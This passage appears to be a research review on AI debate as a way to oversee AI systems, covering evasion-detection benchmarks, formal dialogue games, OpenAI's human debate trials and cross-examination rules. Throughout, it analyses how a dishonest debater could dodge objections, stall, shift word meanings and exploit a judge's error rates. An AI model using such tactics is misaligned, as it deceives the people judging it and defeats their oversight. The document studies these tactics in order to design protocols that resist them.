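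In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report that the best program scored 0.89 on the three broad labels and 0.68 on the nine detailed ones, where the median was about 0.52. In their first version of the results, a baseline program tied with the winner on the detailed labels. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tan and Thien (2026) give revised baseline scores of 0.82 on the broad labels and 0.57 on the detailed ones, both below the winner's.

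The competition scores are somewhat generous. According to *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the organisers accepted a program's label if it matched any annotator's label, so more than one label could count as correct when annotators disagreed about an answer.

The winning team, TeleAI, first had its program look for open non-replies and report a confidence level. The program then re-examined the doubtful ones using definitions and borderline examples, and sorted everything else in a separate step. It labeled what the speaker was doing, then used that detailed label to derive the broad one, which was whether the answer was clear. A debate judge could work in the same order, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Thomas and colleagues found that programs that broke the task into steps did better, but those programs differed in other ways too. When Tan and Thien compared their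 own best prompts, arranging the labels in a hierarchy made no statistically significant difference.

Tan and Thien's best program, built on the language model Grok-4-Fast, found every request for clarification and 88% of the claims of ignorance in a test set of 308 answers, but only 19% of the dodges. It labelled about a quarter of the dodges it missed as implicit answers. This would be a serious mistake for a debate judge, because it credits the speaker with an answer they never gave. The program also labelled 42% of the implicit answers as explicit, which Tan and Thien attribute to treating a relevant reply as a direct one. More capable models may do better.

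Other teams had similar trouble. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its program's main difficulty was telling ambivalent replies from clear ones, and that human annotators also disagreed about this distinction. The first stage of the third-placed program, described in *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), found 88% of the clear replies in the evaluation set, but about 24% of the replies it labeled clear were not.

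False alarms also matter, because they could make an honest debater lose. Only 22% of the answers that Tan and Thien's program labelled as deflections actually were, although some of the others may have been evasive in another way.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from American presidents speaking English. *PolERo* (2026) adds 3,574 pairs from Romanian politics with the same kinds of labels, but its speakers, like the presidents, were trying to satisfy journalists and voters and had not practised against a classifier. A program might catch 80% of the evasions politicians use. But if training rewards a debater whenever an evasion gets through, the debater will come to favour the kinds the program misses, and the program will catch a smaller share.

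In a debate, Bob can point out the dodge, a protection these datasets lack, but the judge can't simply take his word for it.

### Replies to criticism in peer review

A reply that would answer a question may not rebut an objection. If Bob asks whether 341 is prime and Alice says "Yes", she has given an explicit reply. If he objects that 341 is not prime and she says "Yes, it is", she has contradicted him without rebutting his objection. A judge would learn little about the second exchange from the interview labels.

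Peer review comes closer to debate, because authors have to respond to criticism of their work. In *DISAPERE*, Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues (2021) labelled 506 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from a machine-learning conference, about 20,000 sentences. Graduate students in computer science spent more than 850 hours on the labelling. They linked each rebuttal sentence to the review sentences it responded to, and recorded whether the author was, for example, answering a question, conceding a criticism, rejecting it or playing down its importance. Authors rejected criticism in 10.4% of rebuttal sentences and conceded it in 2.7%.

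Authors often responded to a negative judgement as if it were a question. If a reviewer wrote that a comparison was unfair, the author might explain how the comparison worked. This could be an evasion, since explaining a method is easier than defending it, or it could show that the comparison was fair. The labels don't distinguish these cases because they record what kind of reply the author offered. The label "task has been done" means only that the author claimed to have done the task.

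Agreement was about as high as for the interviews. Kennard and colleagues also trained a language model, BERT, to predict the labels, but it performed much worse than the CLARITY programs did five years later.

| Material and labels | Agreement between people (kappa) | Program's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, three broad labels | 0.64 | 0.89 (best in 2026) |
| Interviews, nine detailed labels | 0.48 | 0.68 (best in 2026) |
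| Rebuttals, whether the author agrees or disputes | 0.51 | 0.43 (baseline in 2021) |
| Rebuttals, detailed labels | 0.48 | 0.31 (baseline in 2021) |

The links may be more useful to a debate judge than the labels, because a criticism with no link has received no reply. But trained annotators sometimes disagreed about which criticism a sentence addressed. When two of them worked on the same rebuttals, they chose exactly the same review sentences for 53% of the rebuttal sentences and partly the same ones for another 29%.

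Kennard and colleagues tested two programs on this matching task. One ranked the review sentences by the words they shared with the rebuttal sentence, and the other used a neural network to compare meanings. The word-matching program did better, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.60 against 0.50. A program scores 1 if it always ranks a correct sentence first, and 0.5 if it always ranks one second. Current models would probably beat both programs. Shared words are a poor sign that a reply meets an objection, however. Alice could tell Bob, "I put 5 in both intervals because 5 is a prime," which repeats nearly all of his words, but she would still be counting the number twice.

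## Keeping a formal record of which objections still stand

A judge who relies on memory may forget what Bob objected to, or believe Alice when she says she has already answered him. Logicians have designed dialogue games that keep a record. Their rules determine which moves a player may make and how each move changes the record. In *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, Krabbe compares these games to a laboratory for small experiments with notions such as burden of proof and useful or useless repetition.

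### Commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin set out an influential game of this kind in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Walton (2011) explains in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* that each player has a set of commitments, often called a commitment store, which both players can see. A statement enters Alice's store when she makes it, when she agrees to it, or when it clearly follows from things she has said or agreed to. She can remove it by saying she is no longer committed to it.

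A commitment need not be a belief. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of an accused person who defends his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. Commitments are useful for judging AI debaters because a judge can read what a debater has said but can't inspect what it believes.

The store makes contradictions easy to find. Suppose Alice answers Bob's complaint about double counting by saying that her first interval stops short of 5. Bob later asks her to name the 3 primes in that interval, and she lists 2, 3 and 5. Her store now contains both the statement that the interval leaves out 5 and the statement that it includes 5. Hamblin's game has a move called "Resolve", which asks a player to choose between two contradictory statements. If Alice gives up the first, she is counting 5 twice again, and if she gives up the second, her count is one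 prime short.

In 1995 Walton and Krabbe published a more demanding game, which Prakken reviews. In it, a player who gives a reason for a claim also becomes committed to the link between the two. Alice left that link unstated in her argument about 341. In this game, "if $2^{340}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, then 341 is prime" goes into her store automatically, so the judge doesn't have to guess what she was assuming. Bob must concede or challenge the link in his next turn, and if he challenges it, Alice must argue for it.

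Walton and Krabbe also divide the store into assertions and concessions, and a player has to defend only the assertions. If Bob concedes that 5 is a prime, nobody can ask him to prove it, but he can't challenge it later unless he first takes the concession back. Krabbe points out that the other side has no reason to challenge a concession, since it may be useful to them. This makes it easier for an honest debater to agree with whatever the opponent gets right.

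Retraction is harder to regulate. If players can withdraw statements freely, Alice can abandon each argument as soon as she struggles to defend it and try another. Walton and Krabbe require a retraction to be "effective", meaning that she can't withdraw a statement while it still follows from others in her commitment store.

In most of these games, asking "why?" adds nothing to either player's store, so an unanswered challenge is less visible than a contradiction, and the rules have to make up for this. In Hamblin's game, when one player challenges an assertion, the other must support it or give it up in the next move. Walton and Krabbe go further and require each turn to reply to everything in the opponent's last turn except concessions. In an earlier game by J. D. Mackenzie, when Alice claims something, it enters Bob's store as well as hers and stays there until he challenges it.

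Walton gives an example of a dodge that a pair of commitment stores would not reveal. Alfred accuses a man of stealing a rake and says that Mary saw him take it. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred could question whether she has, or argue that she is reliable this time. Instead, he asks Dana to prove that the man did not steal the rake. "Mary saw him" is in Alfred's store and "Mary has lied in the past" is in Dana's. These statements don't contradict each other, and nothing in the stores links Dana's statement to the testimony it was meant to undermine. (The dodge doesn't do Alfred much good, because Dana replies that the man has a bill of sale for the rake.)

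### A game in which every move has a target

Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) describes a game in which every move has four parts: a number, a player, the thing said, and a target, which is the number of the earlier move it replies to. The opening move has no target, so that part is set to 0.

Each reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it.

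| Target | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Asking why | Conceding the claim |
| "Why?" | Giving an argument for the claim | Retracting the claim |
| An argument | Asking why one of its premises holds, or giving a counterargument that defeats it | Conceding a premise or the conclusion |
| A concession or retraction | None | None |

Players may not reply to their own moves, make the same reply to the same move twice, or attack what they have already conceded. They may return to an earlier move with a new reply and put off replying to a move that might stop mattering.

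The game then labels every attacking move, and the opening move, *in* or *out*. A move $m$ is *in* if the other side has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is *out*:

$$m \text{ is } \textit{in} \iff m \text{ is surrendered, or all attacks on } m \text{ are } \textit{out}.$$

A move is *in* if the other player has conceded it or if every reply attacking it is *out*. Otherwise it is *out*. A move that nobody has attacked is therefore *in*. To work out the labels, one starts with the moves that have no replies and works back to the opening move. The player who made the opening move is ahead if that move is *in*, and otherwise the opponent is ahead. Prakken proves that any finite dialogue has exactly one correct labelling, so two people who agree on the moves and their targets can't disagree about who is ahead.

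To keep her opening *in*, Alice must defeat every attack on it, but she needs only one surviving reply to each.

The primes dispute shows how the labels change. The moves are:

- A1, Alice's opening: "There are 5 primes up to 10, because there are 3 between 0 and 5 and 2 between 5 and 10."
- B2, Bob's attack on A1: "You put 5 in both intervals."
- A3, Alice's attack on B2: "I counted nothing twice. My first interval stops short of 5 and contains 1, 2 and 3. My second contains 5 and 7."
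- B4, Bob's attack on A3: "1 is not a prime."

| After move | A1 | B2 | A3 | B4 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in | | | | Alice |
| B2 | out | in | | | Bob |
| A3 | in | out | in | | Alice |
| B4 | out | in | out | in | Bob |

Alice's rebuttal is false, but it is *in* until Bob attacks it. Once he does, his complaint about double counting is *in* again without his having to repeat it. This is the right result, because without the number 1, Alice needs 5 to have three primes in her first interval.

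If Alice concedes at A3 that she counted 5 twice, B2 stays *in* for the rest of the game and her total of 5 is lost. She can offer a total of 4 only as a new claim.

Now suppose A3 is her evasion: "Splitting a range and adding up the parts is a sound way to count, and Bob has not named one number on my lists that isn't prime." The labels depend on whether the judge accepts A3 as an attack on B2.

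| The judge's decision | A1 | B2 | A3 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It attacks B2 | in | out | in | Alice |
| It doesn't attack B2 | out | in | not entered | Bob |

The first row is the same as the row for the genuine rebuttal. If the judge mistakes the evasion for an answer, the game records that Alice has answered.

### Deciding whether a reply hits its target

This problem doesn't arise in Prakken's game, because its players exchange formulas. A counterargument is legal only if it defeats its target under the logic the players are using, which anyone can check. When the debaters write in English, a person or a language model has to decide what each reply attacks, and the same judgement was difficult for annotators and programs in interviews and peer review. Asking Alice to name her target helps a little, since the judge can then compare two particular passages, but she can name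 B2 even if she has nothing to say against it.

Prakken has a stricter version of the game in which every reply must also be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes the label of the opening move. A surrender is relevant if an attack in its place would have changed that label. After B2, for instance, Bob is already ahead, so a second objection to A1 would not change the label and he may not make it yet. The turn passes to Alice, who must put A1 back *in* or surrender.

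This keeps the players from wandering, but the definition depends only on the pattern of attacks, not their content. Prakken's own example of a move it allows is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round". Once the judge has accepted Alice's evasion as an attack on B2, it is relevant in this sense too, because it puts her opening back *in*.

Bob can still correct the judge's mistake unless Alice has the last word. He can attack the evasion by saying, "Splitting a range works only if the parts don't overlap, and yours do." If the judge accepts this, A3 goes *out*, B2 comes back *in* and A1 goes *out*.

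The judge also can't learn from the labels whether anything is true, even after sorting every reply correctly. If Bob had forgotten that 1 isn't a prime, for example, Alice's rebuttal would have stayed *in*. Prakken proves that the labels match the underlying logic, but only for finite dialogues in which nobody surrenders and the players have made every relevant counterargument that their statements allow. In those dialogues, the player who opened is ahead exactly when the statements that survived challenge justify her claim.

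Prakken also admits that having to name a target rules out some useful questions. Suppose a witness says that a suspect was at home with her on a certain day. A prosecutor asks whether she is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away then. The first two questions set up a contradiction, and they would be much less effective if the prosecutor had to say what they were for.

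### Why the number of attempts matters

The rule against repeating a reply works well for formulas, but in English Alice can say nearly the same thing in new words. If the judge rejects one evasion, she can try another against the same objection. Prakken writes that people are often cooperative enough for conventions to keep a discussion in order, but that self-interested software agents will explore every possibility to avoid losing, so designers may have to build those conventions into the rules.

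Suppose that a judge mistakes an evasion for an answer 10% of the time and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.9^n.$$

If a judge is right about each reply nine times out of ten, and Alice gets five independent attempts to evade a sound objection, the chance that the judge wrongly accepts at least one and lets her escape is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

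The obvious fix is to limit how many replies she can make to each objection. But a judge may also reject a good answer by mistake, and an honest debater then needs a second chance. If that happens 10% of the time as well, the limit has these effects:

| Replies allowed to each objection | Chance that an evasion gets through | Chance that the judge rejects every good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
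| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

At these error rates, a second reply helps an honest debater a lot, but a fourth or fifth helps almost no one except a debater who is evading the objection.

The 10% is only an illustration. The program that Tan and Thien tested on political interviews labelled roughly a fifth of the dodges as implicit answers, and at a rate of 20%, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time. Real attempts probably aren't independent. If the judge recognizes one version of an evasion, a close paraphrase will probably fail too, so five attempts would succeed less often than the formula implies. But a debater trained against a particular judge may learn which evasions that judge accepts. Its first attempt could then succeed far more than 10% of the time, and limiting retries would do little to prevent that.

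A strict limit on replies can also be unfair even when the judge makes no mistakes. Prakken describes a case where the opponent attacks an argument and the proponent's reply, combined with the original argument, supplies the premises for a better objection to that argument. If the rules allow only one reply to each move, the opponent has already used it on the first attack and can't raise the better objection. He thinks strict rules suit discussions with little time, while looser rules suit those where the players have time to return to earlier moves.

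Bob can stall too, by asking why Alice accepts her first reason, then why she accepts the reason for that, and so on, without ever committing himself to anything. Walton would have the players agree at the start on a list of common knowledge that neither has to prove and neither may take back. He compares this to judicial notice, the rule that lets a court accept well-known facts without evidence. If the definition of a prime were on the list, neither player could demand a proof of it. Prakken mentions that a third party could instead be allowed to reverse the burden of proof after a challenge, so that Bob would have to argue against the statement he had questioned.

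### Dropped arguments in competitive debate

In competitive debate, a point that the other side doesn't answer is "dropped" and counts as conceded. This convention resembles Mackenzie's rule that silence implies consent, and it is an effective way to stop Alice from ignoring an objection.

But it also rewards Bob for raising more objections than Alice can answer. If he raises twenty and she has room to answer only five, the other fifteen count as conceded, even if all of them are bad. Bob therefore benefits from including any weak objection that takes Alice more words to answer than it takes him to state.

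The *in* and *out* labels have the same weakness if players can make several attacks in one turn, because a single unanswered attack puts Alice's opening *out*. Prakken offers a looser version of the relevance rule that allows several attacks per turn, for settings such as parliamentary debate where speakers can't reply immediately. The stricter version protects Alice better, because once Bob's first objection has put him ahead, he has to stop and let her answer it. But he can raise his other objections one at a time in later turns, and each turn ends as soon as its player is ahead. So if the debate stops after a fixed number of turns, the winner may simply be the last player to make an attack that the judge accepted.

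To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues chose the opposite rule for the 2018 game, where exposing one flaw is enough to win. Alice could win by showing that one of Bob's twenty objections was wrong and ignoring the other nineteen. Each weak objection Bob adds gives her another target, so he does better to raise only his strongest.

The rule also keeps Alice from benefiting from retries. Under the *in* and *out* labels, five replies to one objection give her five chances, because only one needs to survive. In the 2018 game, she loses the debate the first time Bob exposes an evasion, and she can't switch to another argument without admitting defeat. If the judge accepts 10% of evasions, her chance of getting away with one falls from 41% with five replies to 10%.

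Because of this strictness, an honest debater loses if the judge wrongly rejects her one good answer. And if nineteen of Bob's objections are weak but the twentieth refutes Alice's claim, Alice can still win with a false claim by attacking one of the nineteen. Irving and colleagues were describing fully trained debaters, and a fully trained Bob would have raised only the twentieth objection. A Bob who is still learning may not yet know which of the twenty that is.

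## Why free-text debates let debaters dodge, and narrowing to one disputed claim

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the debate game to test whether its rules favoured the truth. Two people who understood a physics question stood in for the AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, while a judge who knew much less physics tried to pick the better answer. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, so that the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones.

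The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to decide whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount.

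### What went wrong in free text

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their verdicts with those of judges who had read either nothing or a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

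The team then set a stricter target. Judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Testing for this was quicker than measuring a small gain over a baseline, and a format that met the target would give honest debaters a clear advantage.

In the free-text debates, the honest debater often couldn't make the dishonest debater address the weak part of an argument. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had dealt with. Both sides often just repeated slightly different versions of their most convincing point.

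In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what that meant, suggested one possible reading, and added a new question about another part of the problem. Barnes and colleagues explain that this debater was stalling and trying to take control of the discussion. The judge could hardly have distinguished this from a genuine request for clarification.

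A dishonest debater could also mislead the judge by breaking the problem down wrongly and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown than when they presented their own argument. The team therefore wanted a format in which both sides had to build a case and could attack the other's.

These are working observations, not the results of a controlled trial. The team looked for failures and changed the rules as it found them. It mostly worked without outside debaters or judges, and in one debate Barnes argued both sides. In an interview with Filan (2021), she said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. These observations show that such tactics can defeat attentive judges, but not how often they do.

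Some judges did perform badly for other reasons. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (December 2020) that workers from another online service gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers began to accept only people who answered all five questions of a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

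Barnes told Filan that even excellent comprehension might not be enough. Suppose two physicists argue about a problem the judge doesn't understand, and each says the other's argument has a flaw. The judge may follow every sentence and still not know which alleged flaw to examine. The debaters know which one is real, so the team looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge.

### How the debate narrows

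The new rules divide the debate into rounds:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. They simultaneously write two to four supporting claims each, and each whole argument must fit into 250 characters.
2. They simultaneously object to each other's arguments, again within 250 characters. An objection may concern one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
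4. One contested objection, with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round.
5. This continues until the debaters reach a fixed limit on rounds or have no contested objections left. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The 250-character limit in the second step makes it harder for Bob to overwhelm Alice with twenty weak objections.

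Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a longer version of the dispute about primes.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection | Alice's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 3 between 0 and 5, and 2 between 5 and 10 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | The judge decides |

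By the last round, Alice has told Bob under cross-examination that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If Alice had put 5 in both intervals, Bob would have objected to the structure of her argument instead.

Each round narrows the search for an error, as each halving did in the 2018 prime-counting game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) splits a long calculation in the same way, so a debater who always knows which half contains an error can reach a single faulty step among 1,024 in ten choices.

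In an English argument, the conclusion may not follow even if every supporting claim is true. Formal protocols can prevent this. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the debaters first agree on a simple rule for combining supporting claims, such as requiring all of them to be true. A debater whose breakdown of a claim doesn't satisfy the rule can lose immediately.

Barnes and Christiano added a separate question to each round of debates in English, asking which answer is better given the claims made so far. The honest debater can narrow the debate to that question. For example, if Alice argues from a remainder that 341 is prime, Bob can accept her claim about the remainder and dispute only whether it follows that 341 is prime.

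### What it costs to change the subject

In free text, Alice can answer Bob's complaint about double counting with a remark about Euclid, and she loses nothing if the judge doesn't notice. Under the narrowing rules, she must concede the complaint or contest it. If she concedes, it becomes part of her argument. If she contests it and it becomes the next topic, the whole debate depends on it, and a remark about Euclid uses characters she needs for her defence.

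Alice could still try to steer the debate towards one of her objections to Bob's argument. Barnes and colleagues hadn't settled who should choose the next topic, so they let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under deliberately hard conditions. If everything in Bob's argument is true, Alice gains little by choosing which part to attack, as long as the judge can recognise the truth once the claim is narrow enough.

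But a dishonest debater might avoid defeat by wasting rounds. In a later version, a randomly picked debater chose the topic, and Barnes and Christiano found that the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever she was picked. The debate might then never reach a claim that the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano therefore changed the rules so that, after each round, the debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

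Suppose a debater loses 1 point for each choice and gains 10 for winning. Bob can make three choices to reach Alice's mistake and still come out 7 points ahead. If Bob has made no mistake, Alice can make three choices and find nothing, so she loses the debate and 3 points. This works only if Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, which he may not if her argument is very long.

Narrowing can also make an honest debater lose. Christiano explained the 2019 rules in a reply to abramdemski's question *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020) on the AI Alignment Forum. If a debate about $X$ narrowed to $Y$, the judge ignored the disagreement about $X$ and ruled only on $Y$. Bob could therefore be right about the number of primes up to 20 and still lose because he defended an error in one supporting claim. Christiano wrote that the team's newer rules returned to $X$ after settling $Y$ and let both debaters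 argue again. Whoever had made the untenable claim was still penalized, but could now concede it without losing the whole debate.

The team was still testing its rules in August 2020, when Barnes asked in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round.

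### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lied or misled. A judge who finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied should therefore rule against that debater, and should accept any claim both debaters agree on. This makes the judge's job easier, since spotting a lie can take much less knowledge than weighing two whole arguments about physics.

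The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that it can still produce the right incentives. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the judge prefers a fully honest debater to one using some dishonest strategy $s$. They need

$$p(s)>\tfrac12 \quad\text{for every dishonest strategy } s.$$

Two equally matched honest debaters each win half the time, and either would win less often by lying. If both lie, at least one wins no more than half the time and would win more often by being honest. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, no matter how badly the judge handles a debate between two liars.

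Training doesn't start with honest debaters, however. Suppose Alice makes five false statements and Bob makes one, but the judge notices Bob's first. A judge who assumes that one debater is perfectly honest will conclude that it's Alice. Barnes and colleagues worry that judges may reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for being less dishonest. If telling four lies instead of five brings no extra reward, training gives the debater no reason to make that change.

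A commenter on their write-up was more hopeful, arguing that if debates often end when somebody is caught lying, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first, so debaters should do better by lying less. But this depends on how strictly judges punish minor errors, because a debater caught in one will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

Accepting whatever both sides agree on carries a different risk, because two copies of one model may share a false belief that neither will object to.

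*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a later post by abramdemski, objects to having the judge trust claims about huge calculations until someone refutes them. It proposes that the judge assess each new contribution on its merits. A debater gets 1 point for a refutation that seems decisive and 0 for conceding or saying something unconvincing. The debater whose argument was refuted loses 2 points.

Suppose Bob has refuted Alice, and she can think of a false comeback that will convince the judge for now. If $q$ is the probability that Bob then refutes the comeback, she can expect

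$$1-2q$$

points from using it, against 0 for conceding. So she should concede if $q$ is more than a half. If a refuted debater lost only 1 point, the comeback would be worth $1-q$, and she would gain by trying it whenever she had any chance of having the last word.

The post's new scoring would give a debater who has made a mistake a reason to admit it, unlike zero-sum scoring. But after a discussion with a reader, abramdemski conceded that the post gives little reason to prefer the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either system.

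### What a concession or a silence tells the judge

A debate may end before the last permitted round because nobody is contesting an objection. In that case, Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume that any conceded objection was probably valid and that unattacked claims had no obvious valid objections. They were "pretty sure" that this was wrong.

Debaters concede for tactical reasons. Suppose Alice has only a 10% chance of winning. She benefits from raising any objection that would improve her chance, even a bad one that would persuade the judge only 20% of the time. If Bob contests it and the debate narrows to it, his chance of winning falls from 90% to 80%. If conceding would leave him with an 85% chance, he should concede. The judge then treats the objection as probably valid, even though it would have failed four times out of five if Bob had contested it.

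But if the judge takes Bob's concession that seriously, conceding may leave Bob with much less than 85%, in which case he should contest. The right inference from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what the judge will infer.

A contested objection is also hard to interpret if the debate never returns to it. Contesting it suggests Bob thought he could win, but he may have been counting on the next round to be about something else.

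In a reply to abramdemski, Christiano suggested that what the judge should infer from an unchallenged claim depends on how much debate remains. If $N+1$ rounds remain and nobody challenges a claim, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it through a debate of $N$ rounds. If no rounds remain, the judge can infer nothing from the lack of a challenge. Christiano admitted that the assumption would be false early in training, and that even with trained debaters, the judge could conclude only that neither expected to gain much from a challenge. He called the question of what to infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible in this sense "basically the open research question", though he didn't think the lack of a precise answer was holding the work back.

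One of abramdemski's worries was that debaters who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible statement for the last turn. They could then make a statement one turn earlier that takes two turns to refute, and so on back through the debate. The proposed remedy was to end the debate at random, with the same chance after every turn, so that debaters never know which statement will be the last. Christiano instead relied on the judge's caution. With no rounds left, a judge who hears "$X$, because $Y$ and $Z$" should accept $X$ only if $Y$, $Z$ and the step from them to $X$ are self-evident.

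## Cross-examination and the problem of shifting meanings

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps only if the claim keeps its meaning. In the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, the meaning often shifted. A debater had 250 characters to describe concepts unfamiliar to the judge, so most descriptions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater could later say they had meant whatever was easiest to defend.

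### One word, two meanings

Alice's argument that there are 5 primes up to 10 consists of two counts and the step of adding them. Whether each part is true depends on which end points "between" includes.

| "Between" includes | Are there 3 between 0 and 5? | Are there 2 between 5 and 10? | Can Alice add the counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | Yes: 5, 7 | No, 5 is in both |
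| Only the upper end point | Yes: 2, 3, 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |
| Only the lower end point | No, only 2, 3 | Yes: 5, 7 | Yes |
| Neither end point | No, only 2, 3 | No, only 7 | No, 5 is in neither |

No row makes all three parts true, but Alice doesn't have to stay in one row. If Bob disputes the second count, she lists 5 and 7. If he disputes the addition, she says that the second interval starts after 5. Each reply answers his objection and is true on the reading she has picked, so a judge who tests replies one at a time will find nothing wrong. A commitment store wouldn't help the judge either, because the debate narrows to one of these disputes, so Alice gives only one of the two answers and never contradicts herself.

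This is a motte-and-bailey argument, named after a castle with a comfortable courtyard (the bailey) and a fortified mound (the motte) to retreat to. Alice argues that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies $Y$, but $X$ has one reading that is true and doesn't imply $Y$, and another that implies $Y$ and is false. She uses the second reading to conclude $Y$ and retreats to the first when Bob attacks $X$.

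An example from the physics debates is harder to sort out. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a full tub. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower, so "the displacement due to the iceberg" increases and water spills. Suppose the ice weighs 100 kilograms. It must displace 100 litres of water to float. At first, 80 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are below the waterline. After the air escapes and water fills the hole, 100 litres of ice are below it. The displacement of the ice alone has risen from 80 litres to 100, but the displacement of ice and air together is still 100, so nothing spills.

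Alice means the ice alone if Bob disputes that the displacement increases, and the whole iceberg if he disputes that water spills over. Barnes and colleagues point out that the phrase might also cover displaced air as well as water, and that "weight" might mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the air's buoyancy.

Bob can try to explain to the judge that Alice needed the total to rise but has defended only a rise in the ice's share. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining such switches worked sometimes but not reliably. The judge can't rule against whoever says something ambiguous, because honest debaters do so too. Bob can also ask Alice what she means, which is enough when there are only two readings. But if a concept takes more text to define precisely than the judge can read, some ambiguity will remain after every answer, and Alice can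 wait to see which part of her argument Bob attacks before choosing a meaning.

### Questioning a copy

Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination, which works like this:

1. Alice makes her argument, using the ambiguous word.
2. Before objecting, Bob questions a copy of Alice that has seen the debate only up to that point. He might ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
3. He objects to whichever part of her argument the answer makes false.
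4. If Alice then switches to the other meaning, he quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

The copy hasn't seen which part Bob will attack, so it can't pick the meaning that suits the attack. The questioning happens outside the debate, and the judge reads only what a debater chooses to quote. Copying a language model is easy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that one can run the same model several times or remove the earlier messages from its context. Shah and colleagues describe a strict version in which a debater may at any point erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

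In the iceberg debate, Bob would ask the copy whether "displacement" includes the air below the waterline. If the copy says it means only the ice, Bob accepts that displacement in this sense rises but objects that the rise is no reason for water to spill. If the copy includes the air, he objects that the displacement doesn't rise, because the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice.

Alice's copies might also answer inconsistently. Suppose each one independently picks either meaning of "between" with probability one half. After $n$ answers, the chance that Bob has heard both meanings is

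$$1-2\left(\tfrac12\right)^n,$$

which is about 94% for five answers. He can then show the judge two copies of Alice contradicting each other. If the copies favour one meaning, contradictions are rarer.

| Chance that a copy leaves out 5 | Chance of a contradiction in five answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% |

But the lower rows don't help Alice. If her copies nearly always leave out 5, Bob can attack her second count and quote the copies when she tries to include 5 again.

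Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. They didn't compare debates with and without it, so the case for it rests mainly on the reasoning above.

### When the copy won't commit

Alice's copies have a third option, which is to say that the question is badly framed and has no simple answer. If a copy says this when asked whether 5 lies between 5 and 10, Bob has no meaning to attack and no contradiction to quote.

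Barnes and colleagues reply that Alice needs specific claims to make her argument. If her copy won't affirm a claim $C$, she shouldn't be able to use $C$ later, because Bob can quote the refusal. For example, when she lists 5 and 7 as the primes between 5 and 10, he can point out that her copy wouldn't say whether 5 was in the interval. They also suggest that Bob rephrase the question to address the copy's complaint, so that a further refusal looks evasive.

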